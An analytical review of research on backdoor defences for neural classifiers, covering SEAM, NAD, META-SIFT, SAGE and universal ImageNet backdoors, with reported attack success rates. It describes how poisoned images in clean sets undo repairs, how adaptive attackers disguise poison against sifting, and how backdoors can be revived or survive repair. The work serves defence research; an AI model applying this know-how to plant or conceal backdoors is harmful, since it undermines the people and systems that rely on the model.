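SEAM's scores are lower here than on the three image datasets, but for the review classifiers this probably has little to do with backdoors. With only two classes, every mistake on a triggered review produces the attacker's label. A classifier that is right 90% of the time and errs equally on both classes would therefore have an ASR of about 10% even without a backdoor, and its Fidelity could not exceed (90 − 10) / 90, or about 89%. The infected models in Rounds 3 to 6 had an average ACC of 90.15%. If the review classifiers were close to that average, SEAM's 88.30% and 89.16% are about the highest scores possible.

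### The comparison with NAD

Zhu and colleagues compared SEAM with Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) on ResNet18 models infected with TrojanNet, using three sizes of clean set. The table shows Fidelity:

| Method and clean set | MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM, 10% | 96.21% | 97.99% | 96.21% |
| NAD, 10% | 95.34% | 90.15% | 81.24% |
| SEAM, 1% | 96.31% | 94.72% | 89.04% |
| NAD, 1% | 64.57% | 59.35% | 56.35% |
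| SEAM, 0.1% | 91.15% | 88.89% | 85.04% |
| NAD, 0.1% | 30.04% | 21.08% | 18.61% |

Fine-tuning only the last two layers with 10% clean data scored between 44.29% and 51.12%. The MNIST value for SEAM at 10% may be a copying error, since it equals the CIFAR-10 value and the main results give 99.63% for the same kind of model.

The gap at 0.1% is very large and fits the trouble NAD had with small clean sets in other experiments. But NAD's Fidelity score of 18.61% does not show whether the model lost most of its accuracy, kept most of its backdoor, or fell somewhere in between. Earlier tests of NAD with 1% clean data produced both kinds of failure.

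The comparison would also have been fairer to NAD with an ordinary poisoning attack instead of TrojanNet. In TrojanNet, a small network detects the trigger and joins the main network just before the output. The trigger signal therefore bypasses the convolutional layers whose attention maps NAD matches, so the matching probably has little direct effect on the backdoor. SEAM makes its largest changes in the layers near the output, where the two networks join.

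SEAM's own scores at 0.1% are consistent with a noticeable backdoor remaining. If the infected CIFAR-10 model lost about one point of accuracy, as the models without a backdoor did, a Fidelity of 85.04% would mean an ASR of roughly 13%.

In the traffic-sign test, a clean set of 0.1% is 39 images, and there are 43 kinds of sign. At least four kinds therefore had no example, and a random draw would probably miss many more. Yet a Fidelity of 88.89% requires an ACC of at least 87%, so the model probably recovered some kinds of sign that were not in the clean set. If so, recovery restores some old behaviour without retraining the model on it, which makes it more surprising that the backdoor mostly does not return.

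### Attacks that are harder to forget

Zhu and colleagues also looked for backdoors that might survive SEAM. They tested three kinds on CIFAR-10 with the same four network designs, this time with a recovery set of only 1% of the training data. The ranges cover the four networks:

| Backdoor | ASR before | ASR after | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent | 87.70–99.87% | 7.19–9.34% | 89.70–92.80% |
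| Latent-inseparable (Adaptive-Blend) | 97.83–99.12% | 21.56–23.02% | 73.33–75.72% |
| Natural | 71.93–84.73% | 43.15–59.61% | 33.39–54.70% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that SEAM is less effective against the label-consistent attack, the clean-label method of Turner and colleagues, because ASR stayed higher than with Reflection or TrojanNet. But the recovery set used against those two attacks was ten times as large. With 1% clean data, SEAM's Fidelity on a ResNet18 was 89.04% for TrojanNet and 90.57% for the label-consistent attack, so the smaller recovery set may explain the whole difference in ASR.

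Adaptive-Blend is harder for SEAM to remove, even after accounting for the amount of data. The attack is designed to make the features of triggered images hard to distinguish from those of clean images, so retraining the model on its real task also teaches it something about the trigger. SEAM still reduced ASR from about 98% to about 22% and kept ACC near 90%.

Other defences have the same weakness. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes earlier work that also treats a backdoor as one task in a sequence and measures the orthogonality of attacks (roughly, how separate the backdoor is from the real task) and their linearity (roughly, how simply the model's output depends on the trigger). Existing defences did worst against attacks that scored low on either.

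### Natural backdoors

A natural backdoor is an unplanted pattern that pushes a model towards one class because of some quirk in the data, the training or the network. Zhu and colleagues found such patterns in their clean CIFAR-10 models with the kind of search that defenders use to reconstruct planted triggers. SEAM reduced these patterns' success by at most 33 points.

A natural backdoor comes from what the model learned about ordinary images, so a repair that restores the real task can be expected to restore much of the backdoor too. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that fine-pruning, NAD and another pruning method also left most natural backdoors in place. It gives a similar reason, that these methods aim to remove abnormal behaviour without disturbing normal behaviour.

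That paper's test was also stricter, because it involved searching for new patterns in the repaired models. Zhu and colleagues describe finding the pattern in the original model and measuring its success after the repair. A new search of the repaired model might have found a more effective one.

SEAM did better when the recovery images came from the test set instead of the training set, with an ASR of 28.73% to 34.40%. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the images being new to the model. They say this recovery set was also 1% the size of the training data, but it was a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set, which is 1,000 images, or 2% of the size of the training data. Some of the improvement may come from having twice as much data.

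### Entangled watermarks

Zhu and colleagues also ran SEAM on models with entangled watermarks, which are designed so that removing them harms the model's performance on its real task. They varied the size of the recovery set too.

With small recovery sets, the damage appeared as intended. On MNIST, ACC stayed at or below 95% when the recovery set was 6% of the training data or less. On CIFAR-100, a harder version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, ACC stayed below 54% when the recovery set was 5% or less. With slightly larger sets, ACC returned to at least its level before the repair, reaching 99% on MNIST with 10% of the training data and 60% on CIFAR-100 with 8%.

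Entanglement raises the amount of clean data that SEAM needs but does not prevent the repair. Someone who copies a watermarked model and has enough clean data could therefore use SEAM to weaken the owner's proof of ownership.

### Poison in the recovery set

The recovery set was clean in all these tests. Zhu and colleagues also tried putting triggered images into a recovery set of 5,000. One triggered image lowered average Fidelity from 98.2% to 95.2%. With 50, or 1% of the set, Fidelity was 65%.

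Zhu and colleagues describe this as some resilience to poisoning, which seems generous. If accuracy stayed about the same, a 33-point drop in Fidelity means the trigger worked on roughly another third of the images. To do this damage, an attacker has to get poisoned data into the set, which the researchers argue can be difficult in practice.

Pollution should do less harm in the forgetting set than in the recovery set. Forgetting would replace the attacker's label on a poisoned image with a different one, which would train the model away from the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues tested pollution only in the recovery set.

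### Can the backdoor come back?

Zhu and colleagues write that SEAM suppresses a backdoor "instead of removing all backdoor traces from the model". Most of the early features remain, so an attacker who can influence later training might revive the backdoor.

They tested this by fine-tuning repaired models on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, of which 1% to 9% carried the trigger. When the share rose above 4%, or 400 images, ASR returned to at least 89%. They consider such an attack unlikely, because in their threat model the attacker no longer controls the model at this stage.

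The test lacks a control, a clean model fine-tuned on the same 10,000 images, so it can't show whether the poison revived the old backdoor or planted a new one. Training on triggered images can plant a backdoor in a model that never had one, and poisoning rates of 1% are often enough when training from scratch. If a clean model also needed a poisoning rate of about 4%, the experiment would suggest that SEAM had left very little of the old backdoor.

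Tests of NAD, a different repair method, give more direct evidence that suppressed backdoors can persist. Abad and colleagues found that after NAD, the original triggers of four attacks had an ASR of 8% to 10%, but alternative triggers they computed worked on 63% to 85% of images. This result may not apply to SEAM, because SEAM's forgetting stage disrupts the output layers much more than NAD does.

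SEAM could also fail if an attacker designed the model to keep the backdoor separate from the real task. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a model with two complete networks, one for each task, that switches to the backdoor network when it detects the trigger. The attacker would need full control of training, and the unusual structure would be easy to notice.

### An independent comparison on images

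SEAM is missing from some large comparisons of defences. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 repair methods in 122,236 experiments and concluded that most newer ones did not substantially improve on two early methods. Its survey of 18 methods does not include SEAM, so it is unclear whether that conclusion would apply to SEAM.

*UNIT* (2024) does include SEAM, as one of seven existing defences that it compares with a new one. The new method puts a ceiling on each neuron's activation, because triggers often cause unusually high values. All the defences repaired ResNet18 models trained on CIFAR-10, using clean data equal to 5% of the training set. The table shows ASR after repair for six of the 14 attacks and the average for all of them:

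| Attack | Fine-tuning | NAD | SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 9.78% | 4.79% | 1.05% |
| SIG (faint stripes) | 63.94% | 10.46% | 0.68% |
| Trojan | 35.11% | 22.30% | 12.69% |
| Reflection | 74.77% | 52.97% | 21.37% |
| Label-consistent | 58.72% | 4.42% | 23.04% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 48.76% | 49.50% | 24.19% |
| Average of 14 attacks | 28.37% | 12.92% | 8.08% |

SEAM had the lowest average ASR of the seven existing methods and the highest average accuracy, at 91.48% compared with 94.26% before repair. The new method had an even lower average ASR of 3.20%, but a paper's own method usually does well in its own tests.

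SEAM did better than NAD on average here, but by much less than in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. Most of the difference in the averages comes from two attacks, Reflection and Adaptive-Blend, and NAD did better against four others. With 5% clean data, NAD has enough images to work reasonably well, so this comparison does not test the main claim made for SEAM, that it works with far fewer.

The two groups' ASRs for SEAM on ResNet18 are close for Adaptive-Blend, at 24.19% and 21.56%. For Reflection, however, Zhu and colleagues reduced the ASR to 2.10%, compared with 21.37% in *UNIT*. They had twice as much clean data for recovery and measured ASR on images from one source class, which may account for some of the gap. The label-consistent attack also kept a higher ASR in *UNIT*, at 23.04% compared with 9.21%, even though SEAM had more clean data in that test. A defender should probably expect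 SEAM to leave an ASR of around 20% for some published attacks, rather than the 1% to 4% in the main CIFAR-10 results.

### Botnet traffic

SEAM's least favourable result comes from outside image recognition. In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) tested it on a neural network that had to distinguish the traffic of a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, from benign traffic. The botnet was Neris, one of several whose recorded traffic is in the CTU-13 dataset.

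For each 30-second window, the model received 1,152 summary figures, such as the number of connections and the amount of data sent, rather than the raw traffic. The attacker used a decision tree to find the figures that matter most for the classification, then planted a pattern in those figures in some of the benign training examples, which kept their correct label. Malicious traffic with the same pattern could then pass as benign.

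Severi and colleagues adapted SEAM to two classes and gave it clean sets of 1%, 5% and 10% of the training data. It failed to stop the attack with 1%, and reduced the ASR from about 65% to about 30% with 5%. It did better with 10% but did not remove the backdoor completely. They also plotted the F1 score, which combines the share of malicious traffic the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, but they based their case against SEAM on ASR.

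Ordinary mistakes are unlikely to explain the remaining 30%. Severi and colleagues count an attack as successful only when a clean model would have recognised the triggered traffic as malicious, so the two-class effect that limits Fidelity on the TrojAI reviews should be small here.

The type of task may be part of the reason. With two classes, the model can fit SEAM's wrong labels by reversing its answers, and forgetting stops early, when much of the original model may still be intact.

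The clean-label attack's trigger consists of values in the features that the detector relies on most, placed in real benign traffic. The model may treat the trigger as strong evidence that traffic is benign, and recovery teaches it to use those same features again. This resembles the overlap that makes Adaptive-Blend hard to remove. A stealthier version of the trigger made the neural network misclassify malicious traffic even when nobody had poisoned its training data. Forgetting cannot fix these errors because they don't depend on a backdoor.

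Having only two classes cannot fully explain SEAM's result on the botnet detector, since SEAM did well on the two-class review classifiers with just 0.1% clean data. In the Round 5 review models, the backdoor was confined to a small classifier on top of a large pretrained language model, whose weights stayed fixed during training. Recovery could therefore rely on features the attacker had not altered, which the botnet detector lacked.

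Getting enough clean data is harder in security than in image recognition, because checking network traffic for tampering takes expert analysis. SEAM also works only on models that a defender can fine-tune, and many security products use collections of decision trees, which have no clear equivalent of fine-tuning. Severi and colleagues therefore tested SEAM on one neural network, and only against clean-label poison. Their result doesn't distinguish the effect of having two classes from the effect of the poison's correct labels.

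## META-SIFT and the clean set that is not clean

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers planted the poison themselves, so they knew which images to keep out of the clean set. A defender who draws a clean set from scraped or purchased data does not know which images are poisoned. Zeng and colleagues measured what happens when a few poisoned images get into the clean set and tested whether people can find them by looking. They then built META-SIFT, an algorithm that tries to pick a small poison-free subset from a poisoned dataset.

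### Eight poisoned images in a thousand

The contamination test used a traffic-sign model with a BadNets patch backdoor. The attacker had poisoned 5% of the training data, and the attack success rate (ASR) was 97.4%. Zeng and colleagues repaired the model with two methods, each using 1,000 images as its clean set.

Neural Cleanse reconstructs the trigger by finding, for each class, the smallest pattern that makes the model assign clean images to that class. An unusually small pattern is probably the trigger, and the defender adds it to some of the clean images before retraining the model on them.

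I-BAU (implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning) does not look for a target class. It solves

min over θ [ max over δ of average L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, x and y are the images and labels of the clean set, L is the loss, and δ is a pattern of limited size. The inner step finds the pattern that causes the most errors, which in a backdoored model should act much like the trigger. The outer step trains the model to give the correct label despite the pattern. FT-SAM has a similar structure but perturbs the weights instead of the images.

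Both methods train the model to give triggered images their true labels. A poisoned image in the clean set carries the real trigger and the attacker's label, so it trains the model in the opposite direction. The table shows the effect on both repairs and on two detection methods:

| Defence and measure | Size of clean set | Result with no poison | Poisoned images in the set | Result with poison |
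|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-BAU, ASR after repair | 1,000 | 12.58% | 8 | 81.82% |
| Neural Cleanse, ASR after repair | 1,000 | 18.83% | 30 | 62.67% |
| Frequency detector, share of poison found | 100 | 99.95% | 1 | 3.11% |
| MNTD, area under the ROC curve | 1,000 | 99.92% | 10 | 62.78% |

The frequency detector looks for traces of a trigger in an image's frequencies. Guessing would find half the poisoned images, and one poisoned image in the clean set made the detector do worse than that. Every BadNets image has the same patch, so a detector that learns to accept one of them probably accepts nearly all of them. MNTD judges whether a whole model has a backdoor, and guessing would score 50% on its measure.

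According to Zeng and colleagues, I-BAU is more sensitive because it adds the reconstructed pattern to fewer images than Neural Cleanse does, so a few poisoned images can more easily outweigh them.

The size of the errors probably matters too. As in SEAM, an image's pull on the model depends on its residual, the gap between label and prediction, so poisoned images pull harder as the backdoor weakens. Suppose the repair has reduced the probability of the attacker's label on triggered images to 0.01. Each poisoned image then has a pull of 0.99, and eight have a combined pull of 7.9. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on the other 992 images, their combined pull is 9.9.

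Zeng and colleagues tested each method at only one level of contamination, against one attack, so their results don't show how much poison each method can tolerate. Only I-BAU was tested with less than 1% poison. Neural Cleanse was tested with 3%, and MW-Net with 20% wrong labels. Yet Zeng and colleagues summarise the results as a collapse with less than 1% poison, and Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) repeat this in *SAGE* for all five defences in the study. SEAM lost about a third of its Fidelity with 1% poison in its recovery set.

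When Zeng's group drew I-BAU's clean set at random from the poisoned training data, the attack success rate after repair was 96.55%, almost the same as with no repair. This result is still worrying, and Zeng also led the paper that introduced I-BAU, so the group had little reason to make it look fragile.

### What people miss

Zeng and colleagues tested whether people can spot poisoned images by inspecting them by hand. They prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and used a different attack on each set, poisoning 100 images in the same positions every time. They recruited 48 professional labellers from three companies and assigned three different labellers to each set. The labellers saw each image with its label and had to decide whether the image was clean and matched the label.

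They wrongly flagged 9.13% of the clean images. If that rate was the same for every kind of poison, about 818 of the 900 clean images passed inspection. The numbers of poisoned images that passed with them follow from the reported miss rates:

| What the attacker changed | Attacks | Poison missed | Poisoned images left out of 100 | Share of the accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only labels | 1 | 8.33% | About 8 | 1.0% |
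| Labels and images | 10 | 10.8% | About 11 | 1.3% |
| Only images | 5 | Over 86% | Over 86 | Over 9.5% |

Inspection hardly helped when the poisoned images had correct labels, so the inspected set would be almost as poisoned as the original. The labellers missed over 86% of the poison, and flagging 9.13% of the images at random would miss about 91%.

Inspection worked much better when the labels were false, but perhaps not well enough. If the attacker had poisoned 10% of the data, a clean set of 1,000 accepted images would contain about 13 with a trigger and a false label, and 8 such images were enough to undo I-BAU. If the attacker had poisoned only 1%, about one such image would remain in every 1,000 accepted, but nine or ten would remain if the poisoned images had correct labels.

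A defender could ask three people to check every image and keep only those that all three accept. If their mistakes were independent, almost no mislabelled poisoned images would get through, but about 64 of the 100 correctly labelled ones would. The defender would also lose a quarter of the clean images. In practice, people probably miss the same difficult images, so the gain would be smaller. Zeng and colleagues averaged the inspectors' results and did not try combining their decisions.

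The study has other limits. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so both the objects and the changes are hard to see, and Zeng and colleagues leave the effect of resolution to future work. Only three people inspected each attack. Three of the five attacks that changed only images were versions of Narcissus, an attack by some of the same researchers that adds a faint pattern computed to push a network strongly towards the target class. A specialist with larger images and more time might do better, but the labour cost would grow with every image checked.

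### Filters that do worse than chance

Outlier detectors are an alternative to human inspection. These programs score how unusual each example is, so a defender could take the least unusual images in each class as a clean set. Zeng and colleagues tried five, selecting 100 images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes. The table gives the percentage of clean images among the 100 chosen from the class the attacker had targeted:

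| How the images were chosen | Cats labelled "dog" | Narcissus | Poison Frogs | BadNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 83.3% | 90% | 90% | 66.7% |
| Closest to the class's average image | 92% | 90% | 90% | 63% |
| Closest to a class image reconstructed from the model | 93.3% | 0% | 72.7% | 62% |
| Spectral filtering | 82.7% | 94% | 87% | 76% |
| Highest loss early in training | 69% | 82% | 92.4% | 67% |
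| Influence on the training loss | 72% | 88.3% | 91.7% | 70.3% |

Poison Frogs is a clean-label attack that targets one test image and uses no trigger. In 10 of the 20 combinations of filter and attack, the filter did worse than random choice.

Some of the failures follow from how the filters work. The early-loss filter relies on models learning a backdoor quickly, so it treats low-loss images as suspicious and keeps high-loss ones. Mislabelled images also have a high loss, so the filter keeps them too. When Zeng and colleagues gave 20% of the dataset random wrong labels, about 90% of the images this filter selected were mislabelled.

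The reconstruction filter uses the poisoned model to generate an image of a typical dog and keeps the images closest to it. Against Narcissus, every dog image it kept was poisoned. Networks associate the attack's pattern so strongly with the class "dog" that the reconstructed image probably contained it.

### Splitting the data

META-SIFT divides the dataset into two parts so that a model trained on one does as badly as possible on the other. A model trained on a clean part never learns the trigger, so it has a large loss on a patched frog labelled "dog". If some patched frogs get into the training part, the model learns to associate the patch with "dog", and its loss on the remaining ones is also small.

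In symbols, the method looks for the training part B that solves

max over B of Σ L(θ*(B), zᵢ), summed over the examples not in B

where θ*(B) = the weights that minimise Σ L(θ, zᵢ), summed over the examples in B

Each zᵢ is an image with its label. This is a two-level optimisation because the outer problem, choosing B, depends on the solution to the inner problem, training a model on B.

Training on the poisoned images and testing on the clean ones would also give a large loss, so the loss alone can't be used to tell which part is clean. Zeng and colleagues therefore assume that fewer than half the images in each class are poisoned, and they require B to contain at least half of the data, with the same number of images from each class.

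META-SIFT argues that every poisoning attack shifts the data away from the clean distribution, so a model trained on clean data will have a high loss on poisoned examples. This is convincing for attacks that use false labels, but less so for clean-label attacks. In the Narcissus attack, a poisoned picture of a dog still shows a dog, with an added pattern that makes a network more confident that it is one. A model trained on clean images might have a lower loss on that picture than on an ordinary picture of a dog.

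### From a split to weights

An exact solution would require training a model on every possible split, and 50,000 images have about 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ of them. META-SIFT instead gives each image a weight vᵢ between 0 and 1, which says how far it belongs to the training part:

max over v of Σ (1 − vᵢ) Lᵢ(θ*), where θ* minimises Σ vᵢ Lᵢ(θ)

Lᵢ is the loss on image i. An image with a weight of 0.9 counts nine times as much in training as in testing the resulting model. The weights are continuous, so the method can optimize them with gradients.

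CIFAR-10 would still need 50,000 separate weights. A small network with 100 nodes replaces them by computing each image's weight from its loss, so two images with the same loss get the same weight, whatever they look like. The outer objective is larger when high-loss images have low weights, so the small network should learn to give higher weights to images on which the classifier has low loss.

Zeng and colleagues call the classifier and the small network together a Sifter. Training one takes two passes through the data:

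1. In the first pass, train the classifier on everything, with all weights equal to 1.
2. In the second pass, take a batch of images and make a trial update of the classifier using the current weights.
3. Calculate how the losses after the trial update depend on the small network, and adjust that network to raise the outer objective. To save time, use the gradients from only some of the classifier's last layers.
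4. Update the classifier itself with the new weights, and continue with the next batch.

The method stops after the second pass, before the classifier is fully trained. Without the requirement on the size of B, the small network could give every image a weight of zero, so that the classifier learns nothing and does badly on everything. The method avoids this by starting with full weights and stopping after one round of adjustment, which keeps most of the weights high. At the end, it chooses the same number of top-weighted images from each class, which makes the class sizes equal.

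### Five Sifters and distorted images

A single Sifter's results depend on the random order of its batches, so META-SIFT trains five and averages their weights. Each one scores a different copy of the data, with the images randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred, because these distortions tend not to change a model's predictions on clean images.

Zeng and colleagues measured the effect of both choices by counting how many images META-SIFT could select before it included a poisoned one. With a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10, the count was 1,550 with one Sifter, 5,170 with five and only slightly higher, 5,330, with ten. Without any distortion, it was 280, too few for the 1,000-image clean sets in their tests.

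Besides making the weights stable, the distortions may disrupt the trigger. The classifier may have started to learn the trigger in the first training pass, which includes the poison. Moving or blurring a small patch can break its link to the target label, which leaves a picture of a frog that is plainly mislabelled as a dog. Zeng and colleagues point out that distortion alone isn't enough, because the five older filters could select at most 150 clean images even with it.

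META-SIFT took about 500 seconds in total on CIFAR-10, while three of the five older filters needed a fully trained model, which took 5,411 seconds to train. *Q-Detection* (2025), which proposes a detection method that runs partly on a quantum computer, describes META-SIFT as state of the art but criticises the amount of computation its two-level optimisation needs. Zeng and colleagues say its main drawback is memory use, because it has to hold several Sifters and several copies of the data.

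### Reported precision

Zeng and colleagues tested META-SIFT on CIFAR-10, traffic signs, photographs of celebrities and three ten-class subsets of ImageNet, with up to 12 attacks on each dataset. For all 59 combinations of attack and dataset, META-SIFT selected a clean set with no poisoned images in each of three runs.

They also varied the poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, with the same perfect result. The results at the lowest rates are weak evidence, though. If 1% of the dogs are poisoned, more than a third of random selections of 100 dogs would contain no poisoned images. The tests at around 40% are stronger evidence, because a random selection would almost certainly include dozens of poisoned images.

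META-SIFT's precision depends on how many images the defender needs. On traffic signs, it could select about 4,000 images without including any poison when the attacker had switched labels, but only about 2,000 against Narcissus, a clean-label attack. This fits the doubt about whether clean-label poison produces a high loss. Zeng and colleagues consider 5% of the dataset a safe amount to select, which would be enough for Neural Attention Distillation but is only half of SEAM's usual recovery set.

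The selected images then served as the clean set for Neural Cleanse and I-BAU, which repaired traffic-sign models with five different backdoors. The table gives the range of ASR after repair:

| Source of the 1,000 images | Neural Cleanse | I-BAU |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice from clean data | 16.33–19.21% | 5.30–18.82% |
| Random choice from the poisoned data | 59.06–71.34% | 93.29–98.78% |
| META-SIFT's choice from the poisoned data | 14.98–17.56% | 4.50–10.65% |

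The images META-SIFT selected usually worked slightly better than randomly chosen clean ones. Zeng and colleagues suggest that images whose weights stay high under distortion are more typical of their class, and so help reconstruct the trigger more accurately. Typical images might be less useful for preserving accuracy on unusual inputs, but this comparison of attack success rates does not test that. Their tests did not include plain fine-tuning, Neural Attention Distillation or SEAM.

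### When poison is not a minority

META-SIFT failed when half of each targeted class was poisoned. It still did better than random selection, but for a BadNets backdoor with one target class, about 27% of the images it selected from that class were poisoned. Zeng and colleagues consider such an attack impractical. An attacker would have to control 200 million picture-caption pairs to poison half the training data of CLIP, a model trained on 400 million.

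This comparison understates the risk for a dataset with classes, because the attacker only has to outnumber the clean images in the target class, and an ordinary BadNets attack puts all the poison there. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images in each class. An attacker who poisons 5% of the whole dataset adds 2,500 images to the target class, so a third of that class is poisoned. At 10%, the attacker adds 5,000, and at least half of the class is poisoned.

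At BackdoorBench's default poisoning rate, META-SIFT would therefore probably include poisoned samples in its clean set. An attack at that rate is also easier to notice, since the target class would be about twice the size of the others. At low poisoning rates META-SIFT's assumption is safe, but fine-tuning and related repairs tend to struggle at those rates.

### Attackers who know about META-SIFT

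Zeng and colleagues also tested attackers who can see the whole dataset and know how META-SIFT works. One attacker trains a model on the clean images and then adjusts each poisoned image to lower that model's loss on it. This reduced the average loss on the poisoned images from 5.135 to 0.0015. Another trains a set of Sifters and adjusts the poisoned images to raise the weights the Sifters assign them, until the Sifters select only poisoned images for the target class.

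META-SIFT selected no poison in either case. The defender trains new Sifters on the altered data, so disguises designed for the old ones no longer work. But most of the disguised attacks were also no longer dangerous. Narcissus's ASR dropped from 100% to below 10% under both disguises. Only BadNets remained strong, with ASRs of 88.92% and 91.64%, so most of the evidence comes from that attack.

Neither attacker accounted for how the Sifters would change when retrained on the disguised images. Doing so would add a third level to an already difficult optimisation. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether a practical attack could do this.

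### A harder test with pretrained models

People with little computing power often download a pretrained image encoder, keep it fixed and train only a few layers on top. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested several sifting methods in this setting in *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025). Each method had to select the most trustworthy 1% of every class from five image datasets, with 10% to 30% of the target class poisoned.

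META-SIFT had selected no poisoned images in its own tests, but it now selected some for simple attacks such as BadNets, Blended and SIG. It did worst when the attacker had planted the same trigger in both the encoder and the data, particularly on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Zhang and colleagues found that poisoned and clean images are harder to tell apart when only the last layers are trained. This probably explains at least part of META-SIFT's failure, because it was designed for training a whole network.

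Their own method, topological invariance sifting, looks at how images group together in several layers of the model. It has two rules for each class:

1. Group the images in each layer by how densely their activations cluster, and keep only those that belong to the largest group in every layer.
2. For each remaining image, find its nearest neighbours in every layer. Count the neighbours that are the same throughout and have the same label, and select the images with the most.

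A poisoned image of a frog labelled "dog" might be close to other frogs in an early layer and close to dogs near the output, so few of its neighbours would stay the same between layers. The method selected only clean images in 212 of 225 tests, and most of the exceptions were on SVHN. Like META-SIFT, it assumes that clean images outnumber poisoned ones in each class.

A selection of 1% is too small for many repairs, so Zhang and colleagues enlarge it. They train the top layers on both the suspect data and the selected images with randomly wrong labels, much as SEAM does to make a model forget. The model then does worst on clean images, so the defender adds the images with the highest loss to the clean set and repeats the process.

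With a fifth of the target class poisoned, the enlarged set stayed nearly clean up to 20% of the data. The worst case was 7 poisoned images among 2,012, or 0.35%, less than half the rate that made I-BAU fail. Zhang and colleagues write that the error stays below 1% even at 50% of the data, but their counts for one dataset include 82 poisoned images among 2,500, or 3.3%.

### Using known poison

Other recent methods sort the data without a clean set. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) treats manual checking as infeasible and trains on a subset of the poisoned dataset chosen by how informative each image is for the real task. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses a pretrained vision-language model to separate out a clean subset for repairs such as fine-pruning.

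SAGE, by Han and colleagues, makes use of poisoned images that most defences throw away. An inspection careful enough to confirm that some images are clean will probably also find a few that are poisoned, and SAGE uses these as examples of what to look for. On CIFAR-10, its verified set has only 22 images, two clean ones from each class and two poisoned ones.

SAGE first trains a network on CIFAR-100, a separate dataset, to give similar images similar features. It then compares every suspect image i with the verified images j:

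gᵢ = Σ exp(τ sᵢⱼ) gⱼ / Σ exp(τ sᵢⱼ)

Here sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between the features of the two images, gⱼ is 1 for a verified poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, and τ sets how heavily the vote favors the closest images. The weighted vote is gᵢ, and SAGE removes the image if gᵢ is at least 0.5. No part of the network is trained on the 22 images, so the network cannot overfit to them.

Against three clean-label attacks without triggers, SAGE found on average at least 480 of 500 poisoned images and removed fewer than 1,000 images in total. It did less well against backdoors. It reduced the ASR from 91.20% to 13.10% for Narcissus, but only from 93.83% to 46.20% for a version of the Blended attack that uses carefully chosen images.

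In the same tests without triggers, Han and colleagues ran META-SIFT in reverse, removing the 1,000 lowest-ranked images and keeping the other 49,000. This caught at most about 105 of the 500 poisoned images. Removing 1,000 images at random would catch about ten, so the bottom of the ranking was still informative. But META-SIFT is meant to find a small clean group at the top of its ranking, and it can do this even if much of the poison is in the middle.

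The two known poisoned images may be hard to obtain. If 1% of the data is poisoned, a perfect inspector has to check about 200 images to find two. The professional labellers caught at most 14% of clean-label poison. At that rate, inspectors would have to check about 1,400 images and would also wrongly flag around 130 clean ones. Han and colleagues assume a forensic expert who makes no such mistakes.

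A few labeling errors in so small a set could change which images SAGE keeps. Suppose a suspect image closely resembles all the poisoned images in the verified set and none of the clean ones. If the only poisoned images in the set are the two the expert identified, the suspect image's score is close to 1. If the expert also mistook one poisoned image for clean, the score drops to about 2/3. With two such mistakes, it is just under 1/2, and SAGE keeps the image. Han and colleagues did not test SAGE with a contaminated verified set.

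## What verified data costs at the scale of ImageNet

Most of the clean sets discussed so far held 5,000 images or fewer, largely because CIFAR-10 has only 50,000. ImageNet-1K, a standard set of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, is closer in size to the datasets people use to train large image classifiers. Verifying even 1% of it means checking about 12,800 images, and 1% was far too little against one attack.

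### A backdoor into every class

Most backdoors have one target class. Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, built one that lets the attacker choose any class as the target, using a different trigger for each. They poisoned 2,000 ImageNet-1K images, which is 0.16% of the training data and an average of two per class. The attack success rate (ASR), averaged over all 1,000 classes, was 80.1%. Poisoning 5,000 images raised it to 95.5%. Accuracy on clean images stayed at about 69%, the same as for a network trained without poison.

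The attack works with so few poisoned images because the triggers for similar classes share features, so learning one makes the others easier to learn. Schneider and his co-authors measured this by poisoning a single image in each of 100 classes and varying the amount of poison in the other 900. As the poison in those 900 increased, ASR on the 100 classes rose from almost nothing to over 70%. A defender who cares about only a few classes therefore can't save money by checking only the images in those classes.

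### From 1% clean data to 40%

The researchers gave four defences about 12,800 clean images each, 1% of the training data, and stopped any repair that cost more than 2% of accuracy. The table shows the ASR that remained:

| Poisoned images | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Neural Cleanse | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 80.1% | 70.3% | 73.5% | 70.1% | 73.9% |
| 5,000 | 95.5% | 94.5% | 95.2% | 95.1% | 94.6% |
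| 8,000 | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.6% | 95.4% | 95.3% |

Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning had little chance of working. Neural Cleanse looks for one class with an unusually small trigger, but here every class has a trigger. Fine-pruning broke the accuracy limit at its usual setting, so Schneider and colleagues reduced the pruning to 0.1% of the last convolutional layer, which made it almost the same as fine-tuning. Fine-tuning itself failed, which fits Min and colleagues' finding that it works poorly when less than 5% of the data is poisoned.

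Schneider and colleagues then enlarged the clean set until fine-tuning removed the 2,000-image backdoor within the same accuracy limit. This took about 40% of the clean data, or 512,466 images, which they consider more than most victims could check by hand.

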